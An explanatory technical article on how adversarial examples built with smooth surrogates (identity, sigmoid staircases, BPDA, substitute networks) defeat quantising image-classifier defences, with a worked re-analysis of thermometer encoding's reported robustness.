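# How Adversarial Examples Transfer from Smooth Surrogates to Quantising Defences

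## Quantising defences and why gradient attacks stall on them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network classifies a photograph correctly, but once the attacker adds a faint pattern of noise, the network outputs a different label, often with high confidence. Some proposed defences put a quantiser in front of the network. The quantiser rounds each pixel value, or swaps it for the nearest entry in a short list, so that small changes may vanish before the network receives the image.

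Quantisers also obstruct the usual gradient-based attacks, because a rounding step has no useful gradient. An attacker can instead replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, run the attack on that version, and feed the result to the real defence. This often works but sometimes fails.

### The ordinary attack

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified a photograph by shifting every pixel value by 0.007 in GoogLeNet's units. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

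One explanation for adversarial examples is that networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn. This total grows with the number of values, even though each value moves by only ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at ε = 0.031 the score rises by about 95m.

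ε is the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed to any one input value. This kind of limit still lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing*. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice is 0.031, or 8/256. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this value against most of the CIFAR-10 defences they examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

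To choose the directions, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss. The loss is the number that training pushes down, and it is large when the network is wrong; its gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work, takes many smaller steps:

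x_new = clip(x + η · sign(g))

Here g is the gradient at the current image and η is the step size. (Mądry and colleagues write α for the step size, but α has a different meaning below.) If a value differs from its original by more than ε, the clip operation sets it to the nearest value within that limit.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.40, with ε = 0.031 and η = 0.01, and its gradient is −2.3. Only the sign counts, so the pixel moves down to 0.39. The attacker then recomputes the gradient for the whole altered image and steps again. If the sign stays negative, the fourth step would take the pixel to 0.36, so clipping raises it to the floor of 0.40 − ε = 0.369.

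Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks. The restriction to gradient-only attacks matters a lot once a defence removes the gradient.

How well a defence performs also depends on what the attacker knows. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and read outputs, from a gray-box attacker, who knows the network but is unaware of the preprocessing. A white-box attacker knows both. The white-box test is the hardest and the most relevant here, because a defence that passes only the gray-box test may work only because the attacker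 doesn't know about the preprocessing.

### Three hard quantisers

The hard quantiser, q, is the actual defence step. It maps every input value to one of finitely many outputs, called codes, which together form its codebook. A threshold is an input value at which the output changes from one code to another.

The simplest quantiser rounds a pixel value x to one of k evenly spaced levels:

q(x) = floor((k − 1)x + 0.5) / (k − 1)

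Reducing an image from 8 bits to 3 leaves k = 8 levels. For x = 0.40, 7 × 0.40 + 0.5 = 3.3, which is rounded down to 3 and divided by 7 to give an output of about 0.429. Every value from 0.357 to just under 0.5 gives the same output. Xu and colleagues proposed bit-depth reduction as one of their "feature squeezing" methods, and *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) still includes the reduction from 8 bits to 3 among its comparison defences.

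A thermometer code turns a pixel value x into a row of bits. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a defence. In Athalye and colleagues' version, entry j of an l-level code is 1 if x is greater than j/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. (An earlier workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* prints the complement, 0000001111, because there the ones start at the pixel's own bucket and run upward.) Each bit has its own weights in the network, so different pixel values use different parameters. The code also reflects the distance between values. The codes for 0.66 and 0.74 differ in one bit and those for 0.66 and 0.13 in five, whereas a one-hot code, with a single 1 marking the bucket, makes every pair of different buckets equally far apart.

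The most general of these quantisers replaces each pixel with the nearest code in an arbitrary codebook. Rounding is the special case where the codes are equally spaced. Chen and colleagues use a toy problem to show why one might want a different spacing. Each image is a single pixel, with a value near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. The codebook {0, 1} sends both classes to 1, making them indistinguishable. With the codebook {0.6, 1}, the threshold is halfway between the codes, at 0.8, so a pixel at 0.71 becomes 0.6. The quantiser would then remove any change smaller than 0.2 from an image at exactly 0.6. For colour images, a code can be a whole colour, made up of three numbers, and the thresholds become boundaries in colour space.

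### The missing gradient

A quantiser's output doesn't change between two thresholds, so its slope there is exactly zero. At a threshold the output jumps and the slope is undefined. This is true of all three quantisers above.

PGD stalls on a quantising defence because the gradient it follows is zero. Call the trained network f, so that the defended classifier is f(q(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is the gradient with respect to q(x) multiplied by the slope of q. Since that slope is zero, the product is zero however sensitive the network is to its input. Every entry of g is therefore 0, the sign of 0 is 0, and x_new equals x. Starting from a random point inside the budget doesn't help, because the gradient is zero there too. Goodfellow and colleagues met the same problem in 2014 with another step function, the sign function in their own attack, whose derivative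 they describe as "zero or undefined everywhere".

A gradient attack can stall even when the attacker could change the quantised input. The budget lets the earlier pixel at 0.40 range from 0.369 to 0.431. Under 3-bit rounding, that range lies wholly between the thresholds at 0.357 and 0.5, so the attacker cannot change the pixel's code. A pixel at 0.37 can range from 0.339 to 0.401, which crosses the threshold at 0.357, so the attacker can give it either of two codes, 2/7 or 3/7. PGD receives a gradient of zero for both pixels, which doesn't indicate which one has a code the attacker can change.

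Pixels that the attacker can push across a rounding threshold are not rare. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 43% of them would lie within 0.031, the attacker's budget, of one of the seven thresholds. Pushing one of those pixels across changes the network's input by 1/7, or 0.143, which is more than four times the budget. Rounding therefore magnifies the attacker's change at pixels that cross a threshold and erases it at pixels that don't.

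Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the defended network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. When PGD starts from the clean image and runs directly on f(q(x)), robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy and gives no information about robustness. Athalye and colleagues suggest a check for this problem. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image, so every classifier should fail, and if the attack still doesn't succeed, the attack is faulty. PGD on a bare rounding step would fail this check at any budget.

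### Removing noise and hiding the gradient

Designers had better reasons for quantising than breaking PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input, and coarsening the input extends that argument to larger changes. Xu and colleagues describe bit-depth reduction as merging many inputs into one, which leaves the attacker a smaller space to search. Buckman and colleagues targeted the network's linearity. If many tiny changes to the input add up because the network responds in proportion to each, a strongly non-linear step at the input might stop them adding up. They report evidence that thermometer codes lead networks to less linear decision boundaries.

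These claims concern whether adversarial examples exist within the budget, whereas gradient masking concerns whether an attack can find them. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applies it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients and warns that such models are often still vulnerable to examples made on "a smooth version of the same model". *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines masking more geometrically, as the failure of the local gradient to line up usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Masking can arise unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) documents a network whose training had left the loss so sharply curved around an image that the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther away.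 Athalye and colleagues reserve "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design itself guarantees the problem. Quantisers fall into the subset they call "shattered gradients", where the gradient is missing or incorrect.

The literature has not always distinguished between removing adversarial noise and blocking gradients. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, say that reduction to 3 bits can remove small adversarial variations, and also that a defence should ideally be non-differentiable because this makes it hard to attack even for someone who knows it. Xu and colleagues list input transformations and gradient masking as separate kinds of defence and put their own method with the transformations, while the software library *DeepRobust* (2020) lists thermometer encoding under gradient masking. Both classifications are defensible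 because one step can both remove noise and block gradients, to degrees that depend on the settings. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* notes that a code with 256 levels preserves everything in an 8-bit image. Such a code removes no noise, so any real robustness must come from how the network responds to the bits.

Early experiments could not settle how much protection came from removing noise. Guo and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction against gray-box attackers, who built their images for the undefended network and did not account for rounding. Xu and colleagues ran their main tests with eleven attacks that also ignored the defence, and they said that attackers who adapt to it needed further study. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested rounding against an adaptive attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack found adversarial examples for every original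 image even when the defence cut each pixel to a single bit. The average distortion, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 1.38 without the defence to 3.86 with it. Under a fixed limit on distortion, an increase like this can mean that no adversarial example lies within reach.

### What transfer means here

To get a gradient, the attacker replaces q with a smooth surrogate s, a differentiable function that imitates it. The sharpness α sets how closely s follows the hard steps of q, and at high α s is nearly hard. The temperature is T = 1/α. The attacker searches within the budget for an altered image x′ that makes f(s(x′)) wrong. The example transfers if f(q(x′)) is also wrong.

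Transfer more often has a broader meaning, which Goodfellow and colleagues discuss: one adversarial example often fools several networks with different architectures or training data. Attackers exploit this by training a substitute. Goodfellow's 2017 slides describe a target whose weights and learning algorithm are unknown, and which may not be differentiable, and an attacker who trains a differentiable model to mimic it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports an extreme case in which a logistic-regression substitute was trained using 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the images generated with the substitute, at the large budget of ε = 0.3. The two models had been trained separately, so the examples had to work despite every difference between them.

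The smooth surrogate and the defence use the same network f with the same weights. They differ only in that the surrogate applies a smooth function s where the defence applies the quantiser q. A white-box attacker can compute the difference between s and q at every pixel and test each candidate adversarial example on the real defence before using it.

Zhang and colleagues give a clear example of this narrower kind of transfer against a defence that doesn't quantise. The defence gathers predictions from several layers of one network and combines them with CrossMax, which ranks normalised scores and keeps the third highest for each class. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, optimised adversarial examples on the altered model and fed them to the original. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255, PGD aimed directly at the defence left robust accuracy at 54.0%, while the transferred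 examples reduced it to 32.6%.

Such a measurement can easily go wrong. In the same evaluation, an earlier version of the attack ran in several stages and reset the budget at each one, so the total change could grow to several times ε. In the corrected PGD attack, one script saves the finished images to disk and a separate script runs them through the original defence.

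## Smooth versions of a quantiser and how an attack uses them

An attacker chooses a smooth surrogate s and substitutes it for the quantiser, either in the whole calculation or only in the part that computes the gradient. An attacker who doesn't know how the defence works can instead train a network to copy the defended one and take gradients from the copy.

### Surrogates without steps

The simplest surrogate is the identity, s(x) = x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so the network's gradient reaches the pixel unchanged, and it has no sharpness parameter to set. The identity suits rounding because rounding changes a value only slightly, by at most 1/14 (about 0.071) with 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues used the identity against the bit-depth reduction that Guo and colleagues had tested.

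The identity cannot stand in for an l-level thermometer code, because the network expects l inputs for each pixel value. Athalye and colleagues used a clipped ramp for each entry j:

s_j(x) = min(max(x − j/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66 with ten levels, the ramp gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to the next whole number recovers the hard code, 1111110000. (Athalye and colleagues print "floor", which would round all ten entries down to 0. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review, correctly print "ceil".)

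The ramp for entry j has slope 1 when x is above j/l and slope 0 below it, so its gradient only loosely matches which bits the attacker can flip. At x = 0.69, increasing x by just over 0.01 would switch on the seventh bit, but that bit's ramp is flat there and contributes no gradient. The first bit contributes a gradient even though its threshold, 0.1, is too far away for an attacker with a budget of 0.031 to switch it off.

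### Surrogates with soft steps

Chen and colleagues use a weighted average of all the codes c_t in the codebook, in which nearer codes count for more:

s(x) = Σ c_t exp(−α|x − c_t|) / Σ exp(−α|x − c_t|)

As α grows, the weight concentrates on the nearest code and s approaches the hard quantiser. When α falls to 0, all codes get equal weight, so s is the average of the codebook for every x. With two codes, 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−2α(x − 0.5))), an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. At α = 10, which Chen and colleagues used for MNIST, it gives 0.12 at x = 0.4 and 0.88 at x = 0.6. The formula also works for a codebook of colours if |x − c_t| is the distance between two colours. Changing a pixel's red value then changes the weights of whole colours, so the green and blue outputs can change too.

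A staircase of sigmoids builds the steps directly. If θ_j is the threshold between codes c_j and c_(j+1), then

s(x) = c_1 + Σ (c_(j+1) − c_j) · σ(α(x − θ_j)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Each step's slope peaks at its threshold, where it is α/4 times the step's height, and falls off exponentially on both sides. For 3-bit rounding at α = 100, the slope is about 3.6 at the threshold 0.357 and about 0.02 at the code 3/7. A thermometer code can be smoothed the same way, with one sigmoid per bit, σ(α(x − j/l)), so that a bit just short of switching on contributes a gradient. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, use a close variant that keeps only the sigmoid for the step x is on. They built it as part of a defence, and attacking that defence turned out to require a separate surrogate.

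### Surrogates from noise

An attacker can also smooth a quantiser by adding random noise ν to its input and averaging the output:

s(x) = E[q(x + ν)]

*Additive Noise Annealing and Approximation Properties of Quantized Neural Networks* (Spallanzani, Cavigelli et al., 2019) proves that this average equals the staircase convolved with the noise's probability density, so the noise blurs each step. If the density is smooth enough, the result is differentiable. The width of the noise acts as the temperature, and the hard steps return as it shrinks to zero.

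This construction produces several of the other surrogates. Noise from a logistic distribution with scale T gives exactly the staircase of sigmoids with α = 1/T. Uniform noise one rounding step wide gives the identity. Under 3-bit rounding, for example, a pixel at 0.37 with noise between −1/14 and 1/14 rounds to 2/7 in 41% of cases and to 3/7 in 59%. The average is 0.41 × 0.286 + 0.59 × 0.429 = 0.37, the original value. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) concludes more generally, for steps from 0 to 1, that if a surrogate is the cumulative distribution of a random variable, its gradient approximates the true gradient of a noisy network.

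Averaging the quantiser's output still gives the network values that lie between codes. The alternative is to average the loss L, as in E[L(f(q(x + ν)))], so that the network receives only actual codes. *LOTION* (2025), which deals with training networks whose weights are quantised, notes that Gaussian noise makes such an average differentiable any number of times. Its gradient is hard to compute, though, because the chain rule still gives zero for each noise sample. The attacker has to estimate the gradient from loss values alone, and such estimates are noisy when there are thousands of pixel values. SPSA, one of the methods that Wiyatno and colleagues review, shifts all the pixels at once in random directions and compares two loss values. Each estimate takes two queries, whereas shifting the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image one by one would take 6,144. Against a quantiser, the shifts must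 also be large enough to push pixels across thresholds.

Gumbel-softmax puts the noise on the choice of code. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a probability π_t for each code and compute

y_t = exp((log π_t + g_t) / T) / Σ exp((log π_j + g_j) / T)

Each g_t is a fresh random number, −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking the code with the largest log π_t + g_t selects code t with probability exactly π_t. The formula softens that choice into weights y_t, and the surrogate's output is Σ y_t c_t. For pixels, an attacker could take the probabilities from Chen and colleagues' distance weights. As T approaches 0, each sample becomes a single real code, and as T grows, the weights even out. Lowering T makes the samples look more like codes but also makes the gradients vary more from one sample to the next. Jang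 and colleagues therefore start training at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. The method best suits an attacker who optimises the probabilities of codes rather than pixel values.

### Smooth version on both passes

A neural network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input. The most direct attack uses the surrogate for both:

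1. Compute s(x) for the current image and run the network on the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss through the network and through s.
3. Take a PGD step and clip the image to the budget.
4. Repeat, then run the finished image x′ through the real defence, f(q(x′)).

The attacker needs the network's weights and enough of the codebook to build s. If s is the identity, the attacker needs no knowledge of the quantiser, and the attack is PGD on the undefended network. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary PGD, plus the computation of s. The attacker needs the real defence only to test the final image, although testing intermediate images as well can only help.

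Zheng and colleagues' defence shows how much even this crude version can achieve. Their sigmoid staircase for CIFAR-10 has three levels and a sharpness of 25,500 for pixel values from 0 to 1. In principle, PGD can differentiate through it. In practice, the slope is about 3,200 at a threshold and less than 10⁻³⁹ a single grey level away, which is effectively zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. PGD aimed directly at the defence left 78.01% accuracy at ε = 8/255. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the staircase with the identity, ran PGD on the bare network and gave the finished images to the defence, accuracy fell to 34.43%. Most of the apparent robustness was therefore gradient masking. (They call the second attack BPDA, but BPDA would keep the staircase on the forward pass.)

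The drawback is that a smooth version may keep information that the quantiser removes. *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (2020) points out that soft rounding without noise is invertible, so the original values can be recovered from its output. A change too small to cross any threshold still alters s(x) and can therefore affect the network's output. The attack may then raise the loss through changes that the real quantiser erases. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) avoids a similar problem in training. If smooth rounding replaced real rounding completely, the decoder might learn to undo it, so the method keeps real rounding on the forward pass and uses smooth rounding only for the derivative.

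### BPDA: the hard quantiser forward, the smooth one backward

Athalye and colleagues introduced the same split as an attack, under the name backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Compute q(x) with the real quantiser and run the network on the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to q(x), the network's actual input.
3. Multiply that gradient by the slope of s at x, in place of the slope of q.
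4. Take a PGD step, clip and repeat.

The approximate gradient is s′(x) · ∂L/∂z, where z is the network's input and ∂L/∂z is evaluated at z = q(x). Only the direction of each step is approximate. The attacker always computes the loss on the real defence, and so knows at every step whether the attack has succeeded.

If s is the identity, s′(x) = 1 and the attack uses the network's gradient at q(x) as it stands. This special case is the straight-through estimator, which came from training networks with on-off neurons. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) named it and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimator is biased. According to the 2013 paper it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily once the gradient passes through several layers. That result favours an attack on a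 quantiser at the input, where there is only one layer of steps. It concerns average gradients through neurons that switch at random, however, and a pixel that jumps by 1/7 can land where the loss slopes the other way. (The name is also ambiguous. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* keeps it for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of such neurons, while Athalye and colleagues use it for the identity.)

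More elaborate surrogates may not help much. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* reports that the identity worked as well as more sophisticated choices in training. In a PGD attack on rounded pixels, BPDA takes the same step with any of the surrogates for rounding described above, unless the slope is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A pixel's gradient is the network's gradient at q(x) times s′(x), and PGD uses only the sign of this product. These surrogates all rise with x, so s′(x) is positive and doesn't change the sign. The surrogate matters more for thermometer codes, where a pixel's gradient is a sum over bits and each bit has its own slope, and for colour codebooks, where each colour channel affects the others.

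To use BPDA, an attacker needs the network's weights, a quantiser they can run, and a rough idea of what the quantiser does, so that they can choose s. Each step runs the quantiser one extra time, which is negligible for rounding but can take up most of the running time for a slow defence. Athalye and colleagues also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations, because each step is only approximately right.

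### One step on one pixel

This example uses the earlier pixel at 0.37 under 3-bit rounding, with the same budget and a step size of 0.01. The attacker can choose between the codes 2/7 (0.286) and 3/7 (0.429), and the rounding threshold between them is 0.357. The example assumes that all other pixels are fixed and that the loss is 50(z − 0.41)², where z is the value the network receives for this pixel. The surrogate is the staircase of sigmoids with α = 100.

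| | Smooth version on both passes | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Value the network receives | s(0.37) = 0.398 | q(0.37) = 0.429 |
| Gradient of the loss at that value | −1.24 | +1.86 |
| Slope of s at 0.37 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Gradient for the pixel | −3.00 | +4.50 |
| Pixel after one step | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The two attacks use the same surrogate with the same slope but move in opposite directions. The attack that uses the smooth version on both passes evaluates the network at 0.398, a grey value that the quantiser never outputs. BPDA evaluates it at 0.429, one of the quantiser's output values, where the loss happens to slope the other way.

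Here BPDA moves the pixel in the wrong direction. The real loss is 0.017 at the code 3/7 and 0.772 at 2/7, so the attacker should push the pixel down across the threshold. The both-passes attack does so in two steps. BPDA pushes the pixel up to its limit of 0.401, where the code and the gradient are still the same, so the pixel stays there.

A different loss can mislead the both-passes attack instead. Suppose the loss has a tall, narrow peak at z = 0.38. The attack moves the pixel to about 0.364, where s outputs 0.38 and the smooth version has a high loss. The real quantiser still outputs 3/7, as it did for the original pixel, so the attacker has gained nothing. BPDA avoids this failure because it never evaluates the network at 0.38.

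Considering one pixel alone also makes BPDA look more fragile than it is. In a full image, each pixel's gradient depends on all the other pixels, so when some of them change code, the gradient at 3/7 may change sign and release a stuck pixel. This may partly explain why, in Athalye and colleagues' experience, inexact gradients still produce adversarial examples over many iterations.

Which method works better seems to depend on the task. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth version on both passes was "many times less effective" than BPDA against thermometer codes. Jang and colleagues found the reverse in training. They trained one generative model of handwritten digits with Gumbel-softmax on both passes, and another with a straight-through variant that used hard codes on the forward pass. When tested with hard codes, the first model had a loss of 101.5 and the second 107.8 (lower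 is better). In training, however, the network's weights adapt to the soft values, whereas an attacker faces a fixed network that may never have received such values. A rounded image with some in-between greys still looks like an ordinary photograph, but a thermometer code in which an "on" bit has the value 0.06 is unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Training a substitute network

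Both methods above require the network's weights. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, drop that requirement. Their attacker can submit images and read the logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The attacker doesn't know the weights, the training data or that a defence exists. The attack has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the images to attack and add random noise, with a different strength for each copy.
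2. Submit the noisy images to the defended model and record the logits.
3. Train an ordinary differentiable network to output the same logits for the same noisy images, by minimising the mean squared difference.
4. Optimise adversarial examples on the substitute, testing each candidate on the defended model and keeping the successful one with the least distortion.

The substitute approximates f(s(x)) as a whole, with no separate s. The noise provides information about how the defended model's scores change around each image. On an MNIST classifier, examples from a substitute trained with noise needed an average Euclidean distortion of 1.57, compared with 3.10 without noise. A white-box attack on the same classifier needed 1.25, so the attacker lost little by not having the weights.

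Hashemi and colleagues then attacked a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network that Athalye and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. They trained four substitutes, each on eight noisy copies of the 10,000 test images. Using all four together, they fooled the network on all 100 images tested, each of which it had classified correctly, with an average distortion of 2.79 and 69 seconds of computation per image. Attacks using a single substitute succeeded on 96% to 99% of the images but required distortions of about 3.5.

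The 100% success rate doesn't mean that robust accuracy is zero at the usual budget of ε = 0.031 (8/255). Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distortion of 1.74, so an example with a distortion of 2.79 must exceed the budget, changing at least one value by 0.05 or more. The experiment shows that gradients from a substitute are useful against thermometer codes, but not how many of the 100 images had adversarial examples within the budget.

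The logits seem to make a large difference. Hashemi and colleagues also tried a substitute trained only on the defended model's predicted labels. Examples made on it fooled the model on 1% of images at ε = 8/255 and on 69% at 64/255, where even people found the images hard to recognise. Examples made on four separately trained CIFAR-10 networks fooled the model on at most 39% of images, with an average distortion of 7.47. The comparison with the label-only attack is not quite even, because that attack started from only 150 images and used a single-step method.

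The substitute's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. Four sets of 80,000 noisy images require 320,000 queries before the attack begins, and testing candidates takes up to 1,800 more per image. The noise must also be strong enough to change what the network receives. Hashemi and colleagues succeeded on only 12 of 15 images against Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each image with the closest one a generative model can produce. They suspect that the generator removed most of the noise, so the recorded logits hardly varied. A coarse quantiser could have the same effect. If a defence rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, noise weaker than 0.5 never changes the code of a pure black or white pixel, so the substitute's training data don't show how the network responds when that code changes.

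## The test case of thermometer encoding

Two groups attacked thermometer encoding within a few months of each other, using different smooth methods. Buckman and colleagues presented the defence at a workshop in 2017 and a conference in 2018, along with their own attack, which used a smooth version of the encoding on both passes. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA in February 2018, before the conference. On a CIFAR-10 network with no other protection, Buckman and colleagues' attack left about half the test images correctly classified, while BPDA left none.

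Buckman and colleagues needed a white-box attack both to test the defence and to use the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack produces during training. A weak attack would therefore make the network look more robust than it was and train it on examples that were too easy.

### Two attacks that search over codes

Both attacks choose among codes instead of adjusting pixel values. For each pixel, the attacker first lists the codes that a change within the budget can produce.

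On CIFAR-10 this list is short. The networks used 16 levels, so the thresholds are 0.0625 apart. With ε = 0.031, a pixel can move within a range of 0.062, which is too narrow to contain two thresholds. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 93% of them could cross one threshold and so have two reachable codes. Most of the rest are very dark or very bright. A pixel at 0.40 can range from 0.369 to 0.431, which includes the threshold at 0.375, so its code can have either five or six ones. Neighbouring codes differ in a single bit, so the attack only has to set one bit at each of roughly 2,900 positions.

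Discrete gradient ascent (DGA) works with real codes throughout:

1. Give every pixel a random reachable code.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every bit.
3. For each reachable code c, estimate how much the loss would rise if c replaced the current code z, using (c − z) · ∂L/∂z.
4. Switch every pixel to the code with the highest estimate, and repeat from step 2.

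DGA needs no surrogate because it never takes a gradient through the quantiser. However, its estimates assume that the loss changes linearly between one code and the next, and a single step may flip a thousand bits or more.

Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) makes the choice of code gradual. Each code at each pixel gets a score, or logit, u_c:

1. Draw the logits of the reachable codes from a standard normal distribution, and set all the others to minus infinity.
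2. Turn the logits into weights, w_c = exp(u_c/T) / Σ exp(u_j/T), and run the network on the weighted average Σ w_c c.
3. Update each logit to u_c + η · sign(∂L/∂u_c).
4. Multiply or divide the temperature T by a fixed factor δ, and repeat from step 2.
5. After the last step, give each pixel the code with the highest logit.

LS-PGA uses a smooth version of the encoding on both the forward and backward passes, and uses real codes only at the end. The weights have the same form as in Gumbel-softmax, but LS-PGA draws its random numbers once, at the start. If the two codes for the pixel at 0.40 have equal weight, the network receives five ones, then 0.5, then ten zeros.

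Buckman and colleagues found LS-PGA stronger than DGA in every case, so they used it for all their attacks on encoded networks. They set η to 0.01 and δ to 1.2, and ran 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

### The reported robustness

With adversarial training, the thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network kept 79.16% accuracy against LS-PGA at ε = 0.031. The previous best result, from Mądry and colleagues, was 50.00%. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the improvement was much smaller, from 93.20% to 94.30%.

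Without adversarial training, the encoded CIFAR-10 network kept 50.50% accuracy under attack. Taken at face value, this meant the encoding alone protected a network as well as the best adversarial training then available.

Buckman and colleagues looked for other explanations for the gain. The encoding increased the number of parameters by only 0.08% on CIFAR-10, so they thought the larger network was unlikely to explain it. They also found that running the attack for more than 40 steps made no difference on MNIST. Neither check showed that 7 steps of LS-PGA were enough on CIFAR-10.

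"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reports a test in which adversarial examples were made on an adversarially trained network without thermometer codes, then fed to the encoded network. The encoded network's accuracy fell to about 68%. An attacker with full access to it could have submitted the same images, so its true white-box robustness could not be higher than that. LS-PGA had missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 11 in every 100 test images.

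Both attacks had the same budget and took seven steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the difference. Athalye and colleagues later cited this result as evidence that the defence was shattering gradients.

### The re-evaluation with BPDA

Athalye and colleagues used the hard thermometer encoding in the forward pass and the clipped ramp for the gradient. They also ran LS-PGA and got much the same figures as Buckman and colleagues, so the original numbers were not a reporting error.

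| CIFAR-10 network | Attack | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer codes, ordinary training | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 50% |
| Thermometer codes, ordinary training | BPDA | 0.015 | 1% |
| Thermometer codes, ordinary training | BPDA | 0.031 | 0% |
| Thermometer codes, adversarial training | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 80% |
| Thermometer codes, adversarial training | Examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network | 0.031 | about 68% |
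| Thermometer codes, adversarial training | BPDA | 0.031 | 30% |
| No thermometer codes, adversarial training | PGD | 0.031 | 47% |

At ε = 0.015 with 16 levels, an attacker can change the code of only about 45% of evenly spread pixel values, yet BPDA fooled the network on almost every image. LS-PGA had twice the budget and could change nearly every pixel's code, but it failed to find adversarial examples for half the images, even though they existed for almost all of them.

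Adversarial training left the encoded network with 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for the network without the encoding. The two networks also trained on different attacks, so the gap does not by itself show that thermometer codes make a network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute it to the encoded network's training on LS-PGA examples, which were too weak to prepare it for a stronger attack. They did not train an encoded network on BPDA examples, which would have separated the effect of the encoding from that of the training attack.

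*Increasing Security of Neural Networks by Discretizing Neural Network Inputs* (Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2022), a patent granted to Google four years after the re-evaluation, still describes the encoded network as "less susceptible to adversarial attacks".

### How little LS-PGA could change

The printed settings suggest a simple reason for LS-PGA's weakness. Its steps were tiny compared with the random logits it started from.

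If a pixel has two reachable codes and one raises the loss more than the other, the two logits always move in opposite directions, because increasing one code's weight reduces the other's. Each logit moves by 0.01 a step, so the gap between them changes by 0.02 a step and by at most 0.14 over seven steps.

The starting gap is the difference between two standard normal numbers. It is therefore normally distributed with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. LS-PGA changes the final code only if the less harmful code starts ahead by less than 0.14. The probability of that is

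Φ(0.14/1.41) − Φ(0) ≈ 0.04,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The optimisation therefore changes the code of only about 4% of these pixels. Half of them would have ended on the more harmful code by chance anyway, so the attack raises that share from 50% to 54%.

For example, suppose the pixel at 0.40 starts with a logit of 0.30 for five ones and −0.50 for six ones, and that six ones would be more harmful. Even if the gradient has the right sign at every step, the logits after seven steps are 0.23 and −0.43, so the attack still outputs five ones.

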